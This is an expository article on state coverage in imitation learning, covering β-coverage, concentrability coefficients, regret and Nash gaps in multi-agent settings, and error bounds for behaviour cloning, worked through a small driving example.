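# State coverage in learning from demonstrations

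## Learning from demonstrations: the setting and the quantities measured

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by copying recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error against a score. The policy that produced the recordings is called the expert, and the policy fitted to them is called the learner. The method suits tasks where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a numerical reward for it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot control and game playing among the method's uses.

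Recorded demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited. To handle the other states, theorists often assume β-coverage, which means that the expert visits every state with probability at least β, where β > 0. Whether a learner needs this assumption depends on what it may ask of the expert and how we measure its failures.

### States, actions, policies and games

At each junction, a navigation app observes the car's location (the state, s) and recommends a turn (the action, a). The car then moves to a new state. A trip, or episode, consists of H such decisions, where H is the horizon. This process can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) and a reward r(s, a). In this example, the reward could be minus the minutes spent on each stretch of road.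 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to every action in each state, and its value J(π) is the average total reward it collects over an episode. In imitation learning, the learner never observes the reward, which is used only to evaluate the result.

With many drivers on the road, one driver's travel time depends on where the others go, so the problem is a Markov game. Each of m agents takes an action, the joint action moves a shared state, and agent i has its own reward r_i and therefore its own value J_i. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the route app as its running example. A mediator sends each agent a private recommendation, and the expert might be an earlier version of the same app. The policy is then a joint policy, which recommends actions to all agents at once.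 An MDP is a Markov game with one agent, and fixing the policies of all agents but one turns a game into an MDP for the remaining agent.

### How often a policy visits each state

Let d_h^π(s) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h. Averaging over the steps gives the state distribution that most of the theory uses:

d^π(s) = (1/H) Σ_h d_h^π(s)

For example, a driver makes three decisions on a trip (H = 3) and can be in one of three places: the depot, the main road or a side street. In each place, the app has two actions, "main" and "side", and the chosen action determines where the driver is at the next step. Every trip starts at the depot, where the expert picks "main" with probability 0.9 and "side" with probability 0.1. In the other two places, the expert always picks "main".

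| | Depot | Main road | Side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, d(s) | 1/3 | 19/30 | 1/30 |

One trip in ten passes through the side street, but its averaged probability is one in thirty because the driver spends only one of the three steps there. A per-step probability can exceed the averaged one by a factor of up to H, so constants from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) keeps the steps separate. Papers on tasks without a fixed end instead use a discounted average, (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s), where a factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. In that setting 1/(1−γ) replaces H, and *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) calls it the effective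 horizon.

### Behaviour cloning and its error

Behaviour cloning treats the expert's recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. When the states and actions form a finite list, the maximum-likelihood fit is plain counting. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, write it as

π(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

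where N counts appearances in the data, and they let the clone choose uniformly at random wherever N(s) = 0. That last rule is a placeholder, and no data stand behind it. Ten recorded trips from the example miss the side street altogether with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, and the clone then tosses a coin there.

Scoring a clone requires a distance between two distributions over actions. The usual choice is the total variation distance,

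TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. If the expert picks "main" with probability 0.9 and the learner picks it with probability 0.7, they are 0.2 apart. Where the expert always takes the same action, the distance is simply the probability that the learner takes a different one. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, leave out the factor ½, so their errors come out twice as large.

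The learner's error ε is this distance averaged over states, and its value depends on whether those states are the expert's or the learner's. Suppose a learner copies the expert perfectly at the depot and on the main road but always picks "side" once it is on the side street. Its error under the expert's state distribution is 1/30. When the learner drives by itself, however, it is still on the side street at step 3, so it spends twice as much time there as the expert does, and its error on its own states is 1/15. Behaviour cloning minimises the error on the expert's states, but the bound at the end of this section requires the error on the learner's states.

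### Three kinds of access

A learner that has nothing but a fixed dataset of demonstrations can estimate its error only on states the expert visited. Most of the literature calls this setting offline imitation learning.

With a simulator, the learner can run its own policy and see which states it reaches, but it still has no expert action for a state that no demonstration contains. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) study this setting in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, where the learner has demonstrations collected in advance and an accurate simulator.

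An expert who can be queried can supply the missing labels. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents an algorithm for this called DAgger. The current policy runs in the environment, the expert names the action it would have taken in each state the policy visits, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far. This takes the expert's time, and Spencer and colleagues object that a human would also have to give fast steering commands without feeling their effect.

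*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation algorithms by these same requirements, namely whether the algorithm must run in the environment and whether it must query the expert. Work on games mostly separates "non-interactive" from "interactive" learners, based only on whether they can query the expert. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, a non-interactive learner may even know the transition rule exactly, so a negative result for that setting also applies to learners with a simulator.

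### Equilibria and the three gaps

An agent can ignore its recommended action, as a driver can ignore the app. A deviation for agent i is a rule φ_i that maps the current state and the recommended action to the action the agent plays instead. Agent i's value is J_i(π, φ_i) when it applies φ_i and everyone else follows π. The joint policy π is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains from any deviation, that is, if J_i(π, φ_i) ≤ J_i(π) for every i and every φ_i.

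Two drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and each earns 1 if they take different routes and 0 if they take the same one. An app that flips a coin to decide which driver to send to the bridge, and sends the other to the tunnel, induces a correlated equilibrium, because a driver sent to the bridge knows that the other is in the tunnel and so has no reason to switch. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to randomise independently, each with a policy that is a best response to the others' policies. The app does not induce a Nash equilibrium, because its two recommendations depend on each other. If each driver instead picks a route independently with probability ½, they are in a Nash equilibrium, but each earns only ½ on average.

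Three quantities measure how far a learner π falls short of an expert π_E or of equilibrium.

The **value gap**, max_i [ J_i(π_E) − J_i(π) ], is the most that any agent loses when the learner replaces the expert, provided everyone follows the recommendations.

The **regret gap** is R(π) − R(π_E), where R(π) = max_i max_{φ_i} [ J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π) ]. The regret R(π) is the most any agent can gain by deviating from π, so the gap is how much larger that maximum gain is under π than under the expert π_E.

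The **Nash gap** of a joint policy π is max_i [ max_{π_i′} J_i(π_i′, π_{−i}) − J_i(π) ], where π_{−i} denotes the policies of all players except i. It is the most any single player can gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-driver game, suppose a learner app sends the drivers to different routes 80% of the time, both to the bridge 10% of the time, and both to the tunnel 10% of the time. Each driver earns 0.8 on average instead of 1, so the value gap is 0.2. A driver sent to the bridge is still alone there 80% of the time and has no reason to switch, and the same holds for the tunnel, so the regret gap is 0. A learner can therefore match the expert's regret under one reward function while every driver earns less. Tang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the regret gap is zero under every possible reward function and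 agents may use any deviation.

If both drivers independently choose the bridge with probability 0.7, each earns 0.42 on average. A driver who switches to always taking the tunnel earns 0.7, so the Nash gap is 0.28. Viano et al. and Bergerault et al. also define the gap as the largest gain any one player can make by switching. Both 2025 papers by Freihaut's group instead add up the two players' gains in a zero-sum game (where each player's win is the other's loss), which gives a number between one and two times as large.

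When the expert is in equilibrium, its regret is zero, so the regret gap is the most that any deviator can gain against the learner. If the expert is only approximately in equilibrium, with regret at most δ₁, and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then the learner's regret is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are the same thing. A deviation is then just another policy, so the best one earns the highest achievable value, J_max, and

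R(π) − R(π_E) = (J_max − J(π)) − (J_max − J(π_E)) = J(π_E) − J(π).

Tang and colleagues include this short proof, which explains why research on single learners could go so long without a separate notion of regret gap.

### From errors to lost value

The link between wrong actions and lost reward runs through the advantage. Let Q_h^E(s, a) be the reward still to come, on average, if the agent takes action a in state s at step h and the expert's policy takes over afterwards. Let V_h^E(s) be the same quantity when the expert also chooses the action at step h. The difference A_h^E(s, a) = Q_h^E(s, a) − V_h^E(s) is the advantage of a over the expert's own behaviour, and it is negative for a mistake. The performance difference lemma is the identity

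J(π) − J(π_E) = Σ_h E[ A_h^E(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_h^π and a from π(· | s).

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let M_k be the value of running the learner for the first k steps and the expert for the rest, so that M_0 = J(π_E) and M_H = J(π). Then J(π) − J(π_E) is the sum of the increments M_k − M_{k−1}. The two policies in each increment both follow the learner before step k, so they reach that step with the same state distribution, d_k^π. At step k, one takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's, and afterwards both follow the expert. The increment is therefore the average advantage of the learner's action at step k, and summing the H increments gives the lemma. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) states the lemma in averaged form, as H times the expected advantage under π's state-action distribution, and credits Kakade and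 Langford (2002).

Swapping the two policies gives another exact identity, with states from the expert and advantages from the learner. Swamy and colleagues use both versions. The swapped version can draw its states from a fixed dataset, but its advantages depend on how well the learner recovers from its own mistakes. Good recovery is not guaranteed, and this is how errors compound with the horizon.

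A problem is u-recoverable if the expert's advantage satisfies |A_h^E(s, a)| ≤ u for every state, action and step. One wrong action then worsens performance by at most u if the expert takes over afterwards. A missed turn that adds two minutes to a trip gives a small u. After a crash, even the expert can do nothing for the rest of the trip, so u is of the same order as the horizon H. Ross and colleagues need the bound only for actions that do worse than the expert's. Tang and colleagues bound the advantage in both directions, and also for deviated versions of the expert's policy, because to bound regret they must also limit how much more a deviator gains against the learner than against the expert.

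Now let ε be the learner's average total variation distance from the expert on the states the learner itself visits. Suppose first that the expert is deterministic. Its own action has advantage zero, so in state s the learner loses at most u times the probability of choosing something else, which is u · TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)). Put this into the lemma and use the fact that a sum over H steps is H times the average over steps:

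J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ u Σ_h E_{s∼d_h^π}[ TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ] = uH · E_{s∼d^π}[ TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ] = εuH.

If the expert randomises, the same argument can add a factor of 2 to the bound, which doesn't change how it scales. In a game, the derivation applies to each agent's reward separately, so εuH also bounds the value gap. Here εH is the expected number of wrong actions per episode, and u is the most that each one can reduce the total reward.

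In the driver's trip, the value gap is within the bound. Suppose each step on the main road earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. The expert then averages 1.9 and the learner that stays on the side street averages 1.8, a value gap of 0.1. One wrong action reduces the time on the main road by at most one step, so u = 1, and with ε = 1/15 the bound is 1/15 × 1 × 3 = 0.2. The bound is larger than the gap because a wrong choice at the last step doesn't reduce the reward.

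If the same trip takes 100 steps and both policies are unchanged, the learner loses 9.8 and the bound is 9.9. The formula would give 0.1 if it used the error on the expert's states, which is the only error that can be measured from a fixed dataset.

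## What it means for an expert to cover the state space

β-coverage links the error that a fixed dataset can measure to the error that the bound εuH needs. Tang and colleagues define it as a property of the expert's policy π_E: there is a constant β > 0 such that

d^{π_E}(s) ≥ β for every state s,

where d^{π_E} is the state distribution averaged over the H steps. The condition restricts only how often the expert visits each state. It sets no minimum on how often the expert takes each action, and it says nothing about other policies. In the driver's trip, the expert's rarest state is the side street, so β-coverage holds with β = 1/30.

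### Two elementary consequences

Because the probabilities of all states add up to 1,

1 = Σ_s d^{π_E}(s) ≥ β|S|,

and therefore β ≤ 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Only an expert who visits all states equally often reaches this ceiling. In a game the ceiling is often very low, because the state has to record where every agent is. Ten drivers who can each be in one of three places have 3^10 = 59,049 joint states, so β is at most 1/59,049.

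The second consequence concerns the density ratio, d^π(s)/d^{π_E}(s), which compares how often some policy π visits a state with how often the expert does. The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least β, so every density ratio is at most 1/β. For any non-negative function f of the state, this gives

E_{s∼d^π}[f(s)] = Σ_s d^{π_E}(s) · [d^π(s)/d^{π_E}(s)] · f(s) ≤ (1/β) · E_{s∼d^{π_E}}[f(s)].

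If f(s) is the total variation distance between expert and learner in state s, the right-hand side is 1/β times the error on the states the expert visits, which can be measured from a dataset. The left-hand side is the error on the states π visits, where π can be the learner's policy or that policy with one agent deviating.

The factor 1/β can make the bound much larger than the true error. For the learner that stays on the side street, the inequality gives a bound of 30 × 1/30 = 1, which every error satisfies. The true error is 1/15, because the learner's density ratio on the side street is only 2.

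### Support, single steps and actions

A weaker condition, support, requires only that d^{π_E}(s) > 0 for every state s. In a single problem with finitely many states, support implies β-coverage, with β equal to the smallest of these probabilities. With infinitely many states, no expert can have β-coverage for any positive β, since β ≤ 1/|S|, but an expert can still have full support. For example, an expert who visits state k with probability 2^(−k), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, visits every state with positive probability, but these probabilities get arbitrarily close to zero.

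The lower bound can also shrink to zero across a family of finite problems. Suppose that in the n-th version of the trip, the expert turns into the side street on one trip in n. Each version satisfies β-coverage with its own β, but no single β works for all of them, so a guarantee proportional to 1/β becomes arbitrarily weak as n grows.

Per-step coverage requires d_h^{π_E}(s) to be at least β for every state s at each step h. It implies β-coverage with the same β, since the average over steps is then also at least β. The driver's trip fails the per-step condition because the driver is never at the depot after step 1. The distinction matters when the expert's policy changes over time. The driver is on the side street only at step 2, so the recordings don't show what the driver would do there at step 3. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the mediator's recommendations depend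 only on the state.

Mixing the two conventions introduces an error of a factor of H. To show that one of their bounds is tight, Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the expert reaches a certain state with probability 2β, at one step only. Averaged over all H steps, that probability is 2β/H, which is below β when H exceeds 2. The game meets the minimum of β at the step where the state occurs, but not under the averaged definition.

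State-action coverage is stronger in a different way, since it requires the data to contain every action in every state. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, write the per-step version as

d_m = min over h, s, a of d_h^μ(s, a) > 0,

where μ is the policy that collected the data and d_h^μ(s, a) is the probability that it is in state s at step h and takes action a. They take the minimum only over states that some policy can reach, which removes cases like the depot at step 3. The driver's expert still fails, because it never picks "side" on the side street. Yet an imitator has no use for recordings of "side" there. It needs the expert's own choice, and that is in the data.

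### A small density ratio without a floor

Suppose the app's map also contains a closed road that no sequence of turns reaches. The definition of β-coverage applies to every state, so β is now 0. Nothing about the trip has changed, however, and the density ratios on the three original places are the same as before. The largest ratio that any policy can produce there is 20, from a driver who always picks "side" and so spends 2/3 of the trip on the side street, against the expert's 1/30. (On the closed road the ratio is 0/0, which the usual convention sets to 0.)

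Leaving out unreachable states fixes that case, but β can also be 0 because of a reachable state that nobody visits. Suppose the closed road is instead a ferry terminal that a driver could reach with an extra turn, but neither the expert nor the learner ever goes there. β is again 0, but the learner's largest density ratio is still 2, so its error on its own states is at most twice its error on the expert's. A different policy that drives to the terminal has an infinite ratio. Whether the demonstrations cover enough therefore depends on which policies we have to compare with the expert, and researchers in offline reinforcement learning classify their assumptions by this choice.

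### Concentrability over all policies and over one

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed dataset, but the recordings include rewards, any policy μ may have produced them, and the aim is to find the best policy. Its coverage conditions usually bound a concentrability coefficient, which is the largest density ratio over a chosen set of policies. The most demanding version, as Yin and Wang write it, takes the maximum over all policies:

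C_μ = sup over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a) < ∞.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues attribute this requirement to Munos (2007) and several later papers in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), while Yin and Wang cite an earlier paper by Szepesvári and Munos (2005). C_μ is at most 1/d_m, by the same argument that bounds state ratios by 1/β. It can be much smaller, because a state that rarely appears in the data does little harm if every other policy also rarely visits it.

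Rashidinejad and colleagues replace the maximum over all policies with a single target, normally an optimal policy π*:

C* = max over s, a of d^{π*}(s, a) / d^μ(s, a).

If every state-action pair has probability at least μ_min in the dataset, then C* is at most 1/μ_min, but C* can be small even when some pairs have probability zero. On the driver's trip, each step on the main road earns 1, so the optimal policy always picks "main". The averaged probability of taking "main" at the depot is 1/3 under the optimal policy and 0.3 under the expert, a ratio of 10/9. For "main" on the main road, the ratio is 20/19. C* is the larger of the two ratios, 10/9, although β is 1/30 and the all-policy coefficient for state-action pairs is infinite.

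Covering one good policy is enough for offline reinforcement learning because of pessimism, which means lowering the estimate of an action's value when the data contain few examples of that action. This keeps the algorithm from choosing a rarely recorded action because of a chance overestimate, so the resulting policy stays close to what the data support. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that about H⁴|S|C*/ε² samples suffice to come within ε of the optimal value, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also proves a matching lower bound for a "clipped" coefficient that is never larger than C*.

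C* = 1 when the demonstrations come from an optimal expert, because the data policy and the target policy are the same. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when C* is within 1/N of 1, where N is the number of samples, the loss of their pessimistic algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Otherwise, they guarantee only that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

For an imitator, this coefficient is 1 whether or not the expert is optimal, because the policy it is trained to match is the one that produced the data. But the imitator has no reward data, so it cannot estimate which unrecorded actions or states are bad. The coefficient of 1 also gives no information about states reached through the learner's own mistakes or another agent's deviation.

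### Coverage of one-player deviations

In games, covering the target policy is no longer enough, even when the data include rewards. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves this with a one-step game. The first player picks a row to maximize the payoff, and the second picks a column to minimize it.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

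The dataset contains every pair of actions except (a₂, b₁). If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), and if it is 1, the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). The missing pair is a one-player deviation from both equilibria. The data include both equilibria but are identical in the two games, so no algorithm can distinguish the games. Whatever policy pair an algorithm outputs, the two players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in one of the games, however many samples it has.

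Cui and Du therefore require the data to cover (μ*, ν) and (μ, ν*) for every pair of policies μ and ν, where (μ*, ν*) is an equilibrium. They call this unilateral concentration, and its coefficient is

C = min over equilibria of max over h, s, a, b, μ, ν of { d_h^{μ*,ν}(s, a, b) / d_h^ρ(s, a, b), d_h^{μ,ν*}(s, a, b) / d_h^ρ(s, a, b) },

where ρ is the policy that collected the data and a and b are the two players' actions. When C is finite, their pessimistic algorithm finds a policy pair whose summed gains from switching are of order √(C|S|ABH³/n), up to logarithmic factors, from n recorded episodes, with A and B the numbers of actions. They also show that no weaker condition suffices. Since some conditions are neither weaker nor stronger than others, they note that a different minimal condition could still exist.

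Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion at the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, for games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their condition, low "relative uncertainty", limits how uncertain value estimates from the data can be when the players follow an equilibrium or when only one player deviates from it. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning an equilibrium efficiently in these games.

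Covering only one-player deviations requires much less data when there are many players. If five players each have four actions, there are 4^5 = 1,024 joint actions, but only 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 of them differ from a given joint action in at most one player's action. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, object that the condition is circular, because one must know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. In their setting, where actions don't affect later states, they instead require coverage of one-player deviations from a known reference policy.

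For an imitator, the natural reference policy is the expert, and Freihaut and colleagues define deviation coefficients for imitation this way. This removes only part of the circularity, because after a deviation the other agents' behaviour depends on what the expert recommends in states it may never have visited. The demonstrations alone may therefore not show where the deviation leads.

Learning from demonstrations also changes the reason for covering deviations. In Cui and Du's game, the learner needs the payoff of a deviation to work out whether it is profitable. A learner with demonstrations from either equilibrium could copy the recorded pair. It has difficulty only in longer games, where a deviation leads to a new state and the learner must know how the expert would respond there.

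### What the cited precedent assumes

Tang and colleagues describe state coverage as a common assumption and cite Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) as an example. That paper, *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, makes a considerably stronger assumption called β-reachability, which means that every joint Markov policy reaches every state with probability at least β. This is a property of the environment, and the paper's setting has no expert or demonstrations. All players run the same learning algorithm and observe losses only for the states and actions they encounter. They hold their policies fixed during each block of episodes, and β-reachability guarantees that each block contains enough visits to every state to estimate the value of every action.

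The driver's trip satisfies β-coverage but not β-reachability, because a driver who always picks "main" never reaches the side street. Conversely, β-reachability implies coverage by any expert whose policy depends only on the state. Erez and colleagues give each step its own set of states, so a probability of β at the relevant step becomes β/H in Tang and colleagues' average. Erez and colleagues' paper is therefore a precedent for assuming a lower bound on state probabilities, but not for expecting an expert's demonstrations to satisfy one.

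### From the strongest condition to the weakest

When applied only to states, each condition in the table implies the one in the next row. Converting the first condition into the second involves the factor of H given above.

| Condition | Requirement | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| β-reachability | Every policy visits every state with probability at least β | Erez and colleagues |
| β-coverage | The expert visits every state with probability at least β | Tang and colleagues |
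| All-policy concentrability | No policy's density ratio exceeds a finite constant | Munos |
| One-player-deviation coverage | The same, for the target policy and all one-player deviations from it | Cui and Du; Zhong and colleagues |
| Single-policy concentrability | The same, for the target policy alone | Rashidinejad and colleagues; Li and colleagues |

The first implication holds because the expert's policy is one of the policies in question, and the second because density ratios are at most 1/β. The rest hold because each row takes the maximum over a smaller set of policies than the row before it. None of the implications can be reversed. The trip and the closed road are counterexamples to the converses of the first two. Data can satisfy one-player-deviation coverage while missing a state that agents reach only when two of them deviate together, and can satisfy single-policy concentrability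 while missing a state that one deviator can reach alone.

The offline papers in the last three rows impose their conditions on state-action pairs, which is stronger than imposing them on states. If every state-action pair has probability at least d_m, then every state has probability at least A·d_m, where A is the number of actions. The converse fails for any expert that never takes some action, because every pair containing that action has probability zero.

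### Three test cases

If the expert and the transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, the expert follows one path and visits at most H different states. β-coverage is then impossible whenever |S| > H. Randomness in the environment can make state coverage possible, but a deterministic expert still can't achieve state-action coverage if there are two or more actions.

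A problem with a single state shows how much these two conditions can differ. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) study a choice between two slot-machine arms, with data from a policy that always pulls the first. The expert is always in the only state, so β has its highest possible value, 1, but the data contain nothing about the second arm. The first arm pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always pulls it, even when the second arm is better. After deployment, the Bayesian agent tries the second arm and keeps pulling it if it pays more. An imitator doesn't face this choice, because its task is to pull the arm the expert pulls.

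Suppose the environment sometimes restarts: after each decision, the car has a 30% chance of being moved to one of the three places, chosen uniformly at random, whatever the driver chose. Under any policy, each place then has probability at least 0.3/3 = 0.1 at steps 2 and 3. Even an expert who always picks "main" has an averaged probability of 1/15 on the side street, so β is 1/15. On longer trips, the lower bound on the averaged probability rises towards 0.1. Without restarts, 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon, because reaching some states may take a long run of unlikely choices. Restarts only have this effect if they can lead to every state. If they always returned the car to the depot, the same expert would never reach the side street and β would be 0.

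Suppose two drivers can each be in one of three places, which gives nine joint states. Each episode starts in one of the nine uniformly at random and lasts three steps. Every joint state has probability 1/9 at step 1, so its probability averaged over the three steps is at least 1/27 under any policy. β-coverage therefore holds with β = 1/27 even if the expert always sends both drivers to the main road, and no deviation can produce a density ratio above 27. With H steps and |S| joint states, a uniformly random start gives β ≥ 1/(H|S|).

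This guarantee depends on the expert acting the same way at every step. If its recommendations change over time, the state must include the step number, and "both drivers on the side street at step 3" becomes a separate state. The expert who sends everyone to the main road never visits that state, so β drops from 1/27 to 0.

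## When a single learner can do without coverage

A learner that copies the expert's actions tends to stay in states that the expert often visits. With one decision-maker, this limits the harm from gaps in the demonstrations, even when β is 0. Coverage matters again when the learner cannot copy the expert closely, however much data it has.

### The expected cost of a missed state

Take an expert that always chooses the same action in a given state, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The clone repeats the expert's action in every recorded state and does something arbitrary elsewhere. If an expert episode passes through state s with probability q, then N independent demonstrations all miss s with probability (1−q)^N. The clone makes the same choices as the expert until it enters its first unrecorded state, so the probability that this first state is s is at most q. After that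 it can lose at most H. The expected cost of missing s is therefore at most

H · q(1 − q)^N.

A common state is almost certain to be in the data, and a very rare one hardly ever comes up, so the worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 1/(N+1), where the expression is just below H/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. For 100 demonstrations of a 100-step task, H/(eN) is 0.37, out of a possible reward of 100.

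| Probability q of visiting s | Chance that all 100 demonstrations miss s | Expected cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A guarantee proportional to 1/β gets steadily worse down this table, while the expected cost peaks near q = 1/N and then falls to zero. The calculation assumes that the clone reaches s no more often than the expert does, so it doesn't apply if someone else can steer the clone there.

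In the driver's trip, the expert itself chooses the side street one time in ten. If ten recorded trips all miss it, they also contain no "side" action at the depot, so the clone never turns into the side street and the gap adds no loss. Suppose instead that a road closure diverts one trip in ten. The closure diverts the clone just as often, and with probability 0.35 the clone has no recording to follow and picks between two actions with equal probability. A wrong choice loses one step on the main road, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.35 × ½, or about 0.017.

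### Adding up the missed states

Summing the same limit over all states bounds the clone's total expected loss by |S|H/(eN), assuming the expert acts the same way at every step. If the expert's policy can change from step to step, a recording of state s at step 2 doesn't show what the expert does in s at step 3, so the sum runs over |S|H pairs of states and steps and the bound becomes |S|H²/(eN). With 1,000 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, the two bounds are 0.37 and 37.

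In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) analyse the version in which the policy can change. They assume finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, but nothing about which states the expert visits. For a deterministic expert, they show that the clone errs on at most about 4|S|/(9N) of the expert's steps on average, which gives an expected loss of order |S|H²/N.

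They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. In their worst case, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and moves the learner to a new state drawn from a fixed distribution. Any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. All but two of the states have probability 1/(N+1), the worst value of q in the calculation above. In a state absent from the demonstrations, the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess loses all the remaining reward. Querying the expert during N practice episodes doesn't help, because a learner that departs from the expert's action reaches the dead end and learns nothing more from that episode.

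Knowing the transition rule helps. Rajaraman and colleagues design an algorithm for this case that splits the recordings in half. It copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state after passing through one missing from the first half, then chooses the missing actions to reproduce those frequencies. With a deterministic expert, the loss is at most of order |S|H^{3/2}/N, and the lower bound is of order |S|H/N.

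Without a simulator, an expert that randomises adds only a factor of log N to the rate. This is surprising because the clone's action frequencies approach the expert's slowly. Even with only one state, the total variation distance between them shrinks at a rate of about √(A/N), where A is the number of actions. The proof does not use that distance. It replaces the clone with one that always takes the first action recorded for each state and step, which has the same expected value. It then compares this second clone with an imaginary one that takes the same recorded actions but draws a new action from the expert wherever none was recorded. The imaginary clone does as well as the expert on average, and the two clones differ only in episodes that reach a state and step with no recorded action.

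### Counting policies instead of states

Counting states is little use when the state is a camera image, since almost no image occurs twice. Foster and colleagues count candidate policies instead. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy, and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. The learner picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

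J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The bound does not depend on β or the number of states, and it depends on the horizon only if a longer task allows a larger total reward. For a million candidate policies, R = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 1.4.

The proof works with whole episodes. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert choose different actions at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both follow the same path up to their first disagreement. The two policies earn the same reward in an episode without a disagreement, and their rewards differ by at most R in any other, so the value gap is at most Rρ. A standard result on maximum likelihood then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over episodes, Σ(√P − √Q)², by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N,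 and ρ is at most four times that squared distance. The usual analysis needs a density ratio to get from the expert's states to the learner's, but this proof doesn't, because ρ is the same under both policies.

This result is compatible with the H² lower bound. A class that contains every deterministic policy for |S| states and A actions has log|Π| = |S| log A if the policy stays the same over time, and H|S| log A if each step has its own policy. With R = H, the result's bound is linear in H for the fixed policy and quadratic for the changing one, as in the sums over missed states. Foster and colleagues consider the linear case the relevant one in practice, since virtually all empirical work uses one set of parameters for all steps.

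They also show that the linear rate is the best possible for general policy classes. In their example, which has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, any learner loses at least a constant times H/N, even if it can query the expert and every mistake is easy to undo. Querying can still help with some classes, such as those with a separate policy for each step.

Their bound shrinks more slowly when the expert randomises, in proportion to 1/√N, and they prove that this is unavoidable. This is consistent with the log N/N rate in the earlier work because Rajaraman and colleagues bound an average over datasets. Suppose an expert with a single decision picks the rewarded action half the time. After 100 demonstrations, the clone's frequency of picking it is typically about 0.05 too high or too low. These errors cancel in the average over datasets, but not for a user who has only one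 dataset.

Experiments also supported the horizon result. Foster and colleagues cloned trained agents for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, and varied task length while keeping the reward on a fixed scale. The clone's loss did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. Simplified tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

### How errors compound

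All of these guarantees rely on the learner's error shrinking as data accumulate. Suppose instead that the learner keeps disagreeing with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps. An episode with the expert in control then contains at least one disagreement with probability at most Hε. By the symmetry of ρ, the same holds when the learner is in control. One disagreement can cost up to H, so

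J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ H²ε.

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010, and it is the main reason for behaviour cloning's reputation for compounding errors. If the learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step of a 100-step task and receives no reward after its first error, its expected loss is 4.9, compared with a bound of 10.

A learner can come even closer to the bound, H²ε, when every mistake is easy to undo. On the 100-step version of the driver's trip, the learner that stays on the side street errs on 0.1% of the expert's steps, so the bound is again 10, and the learner loses 9.8. It never makes the single correct turn that would bring it back to the main road.

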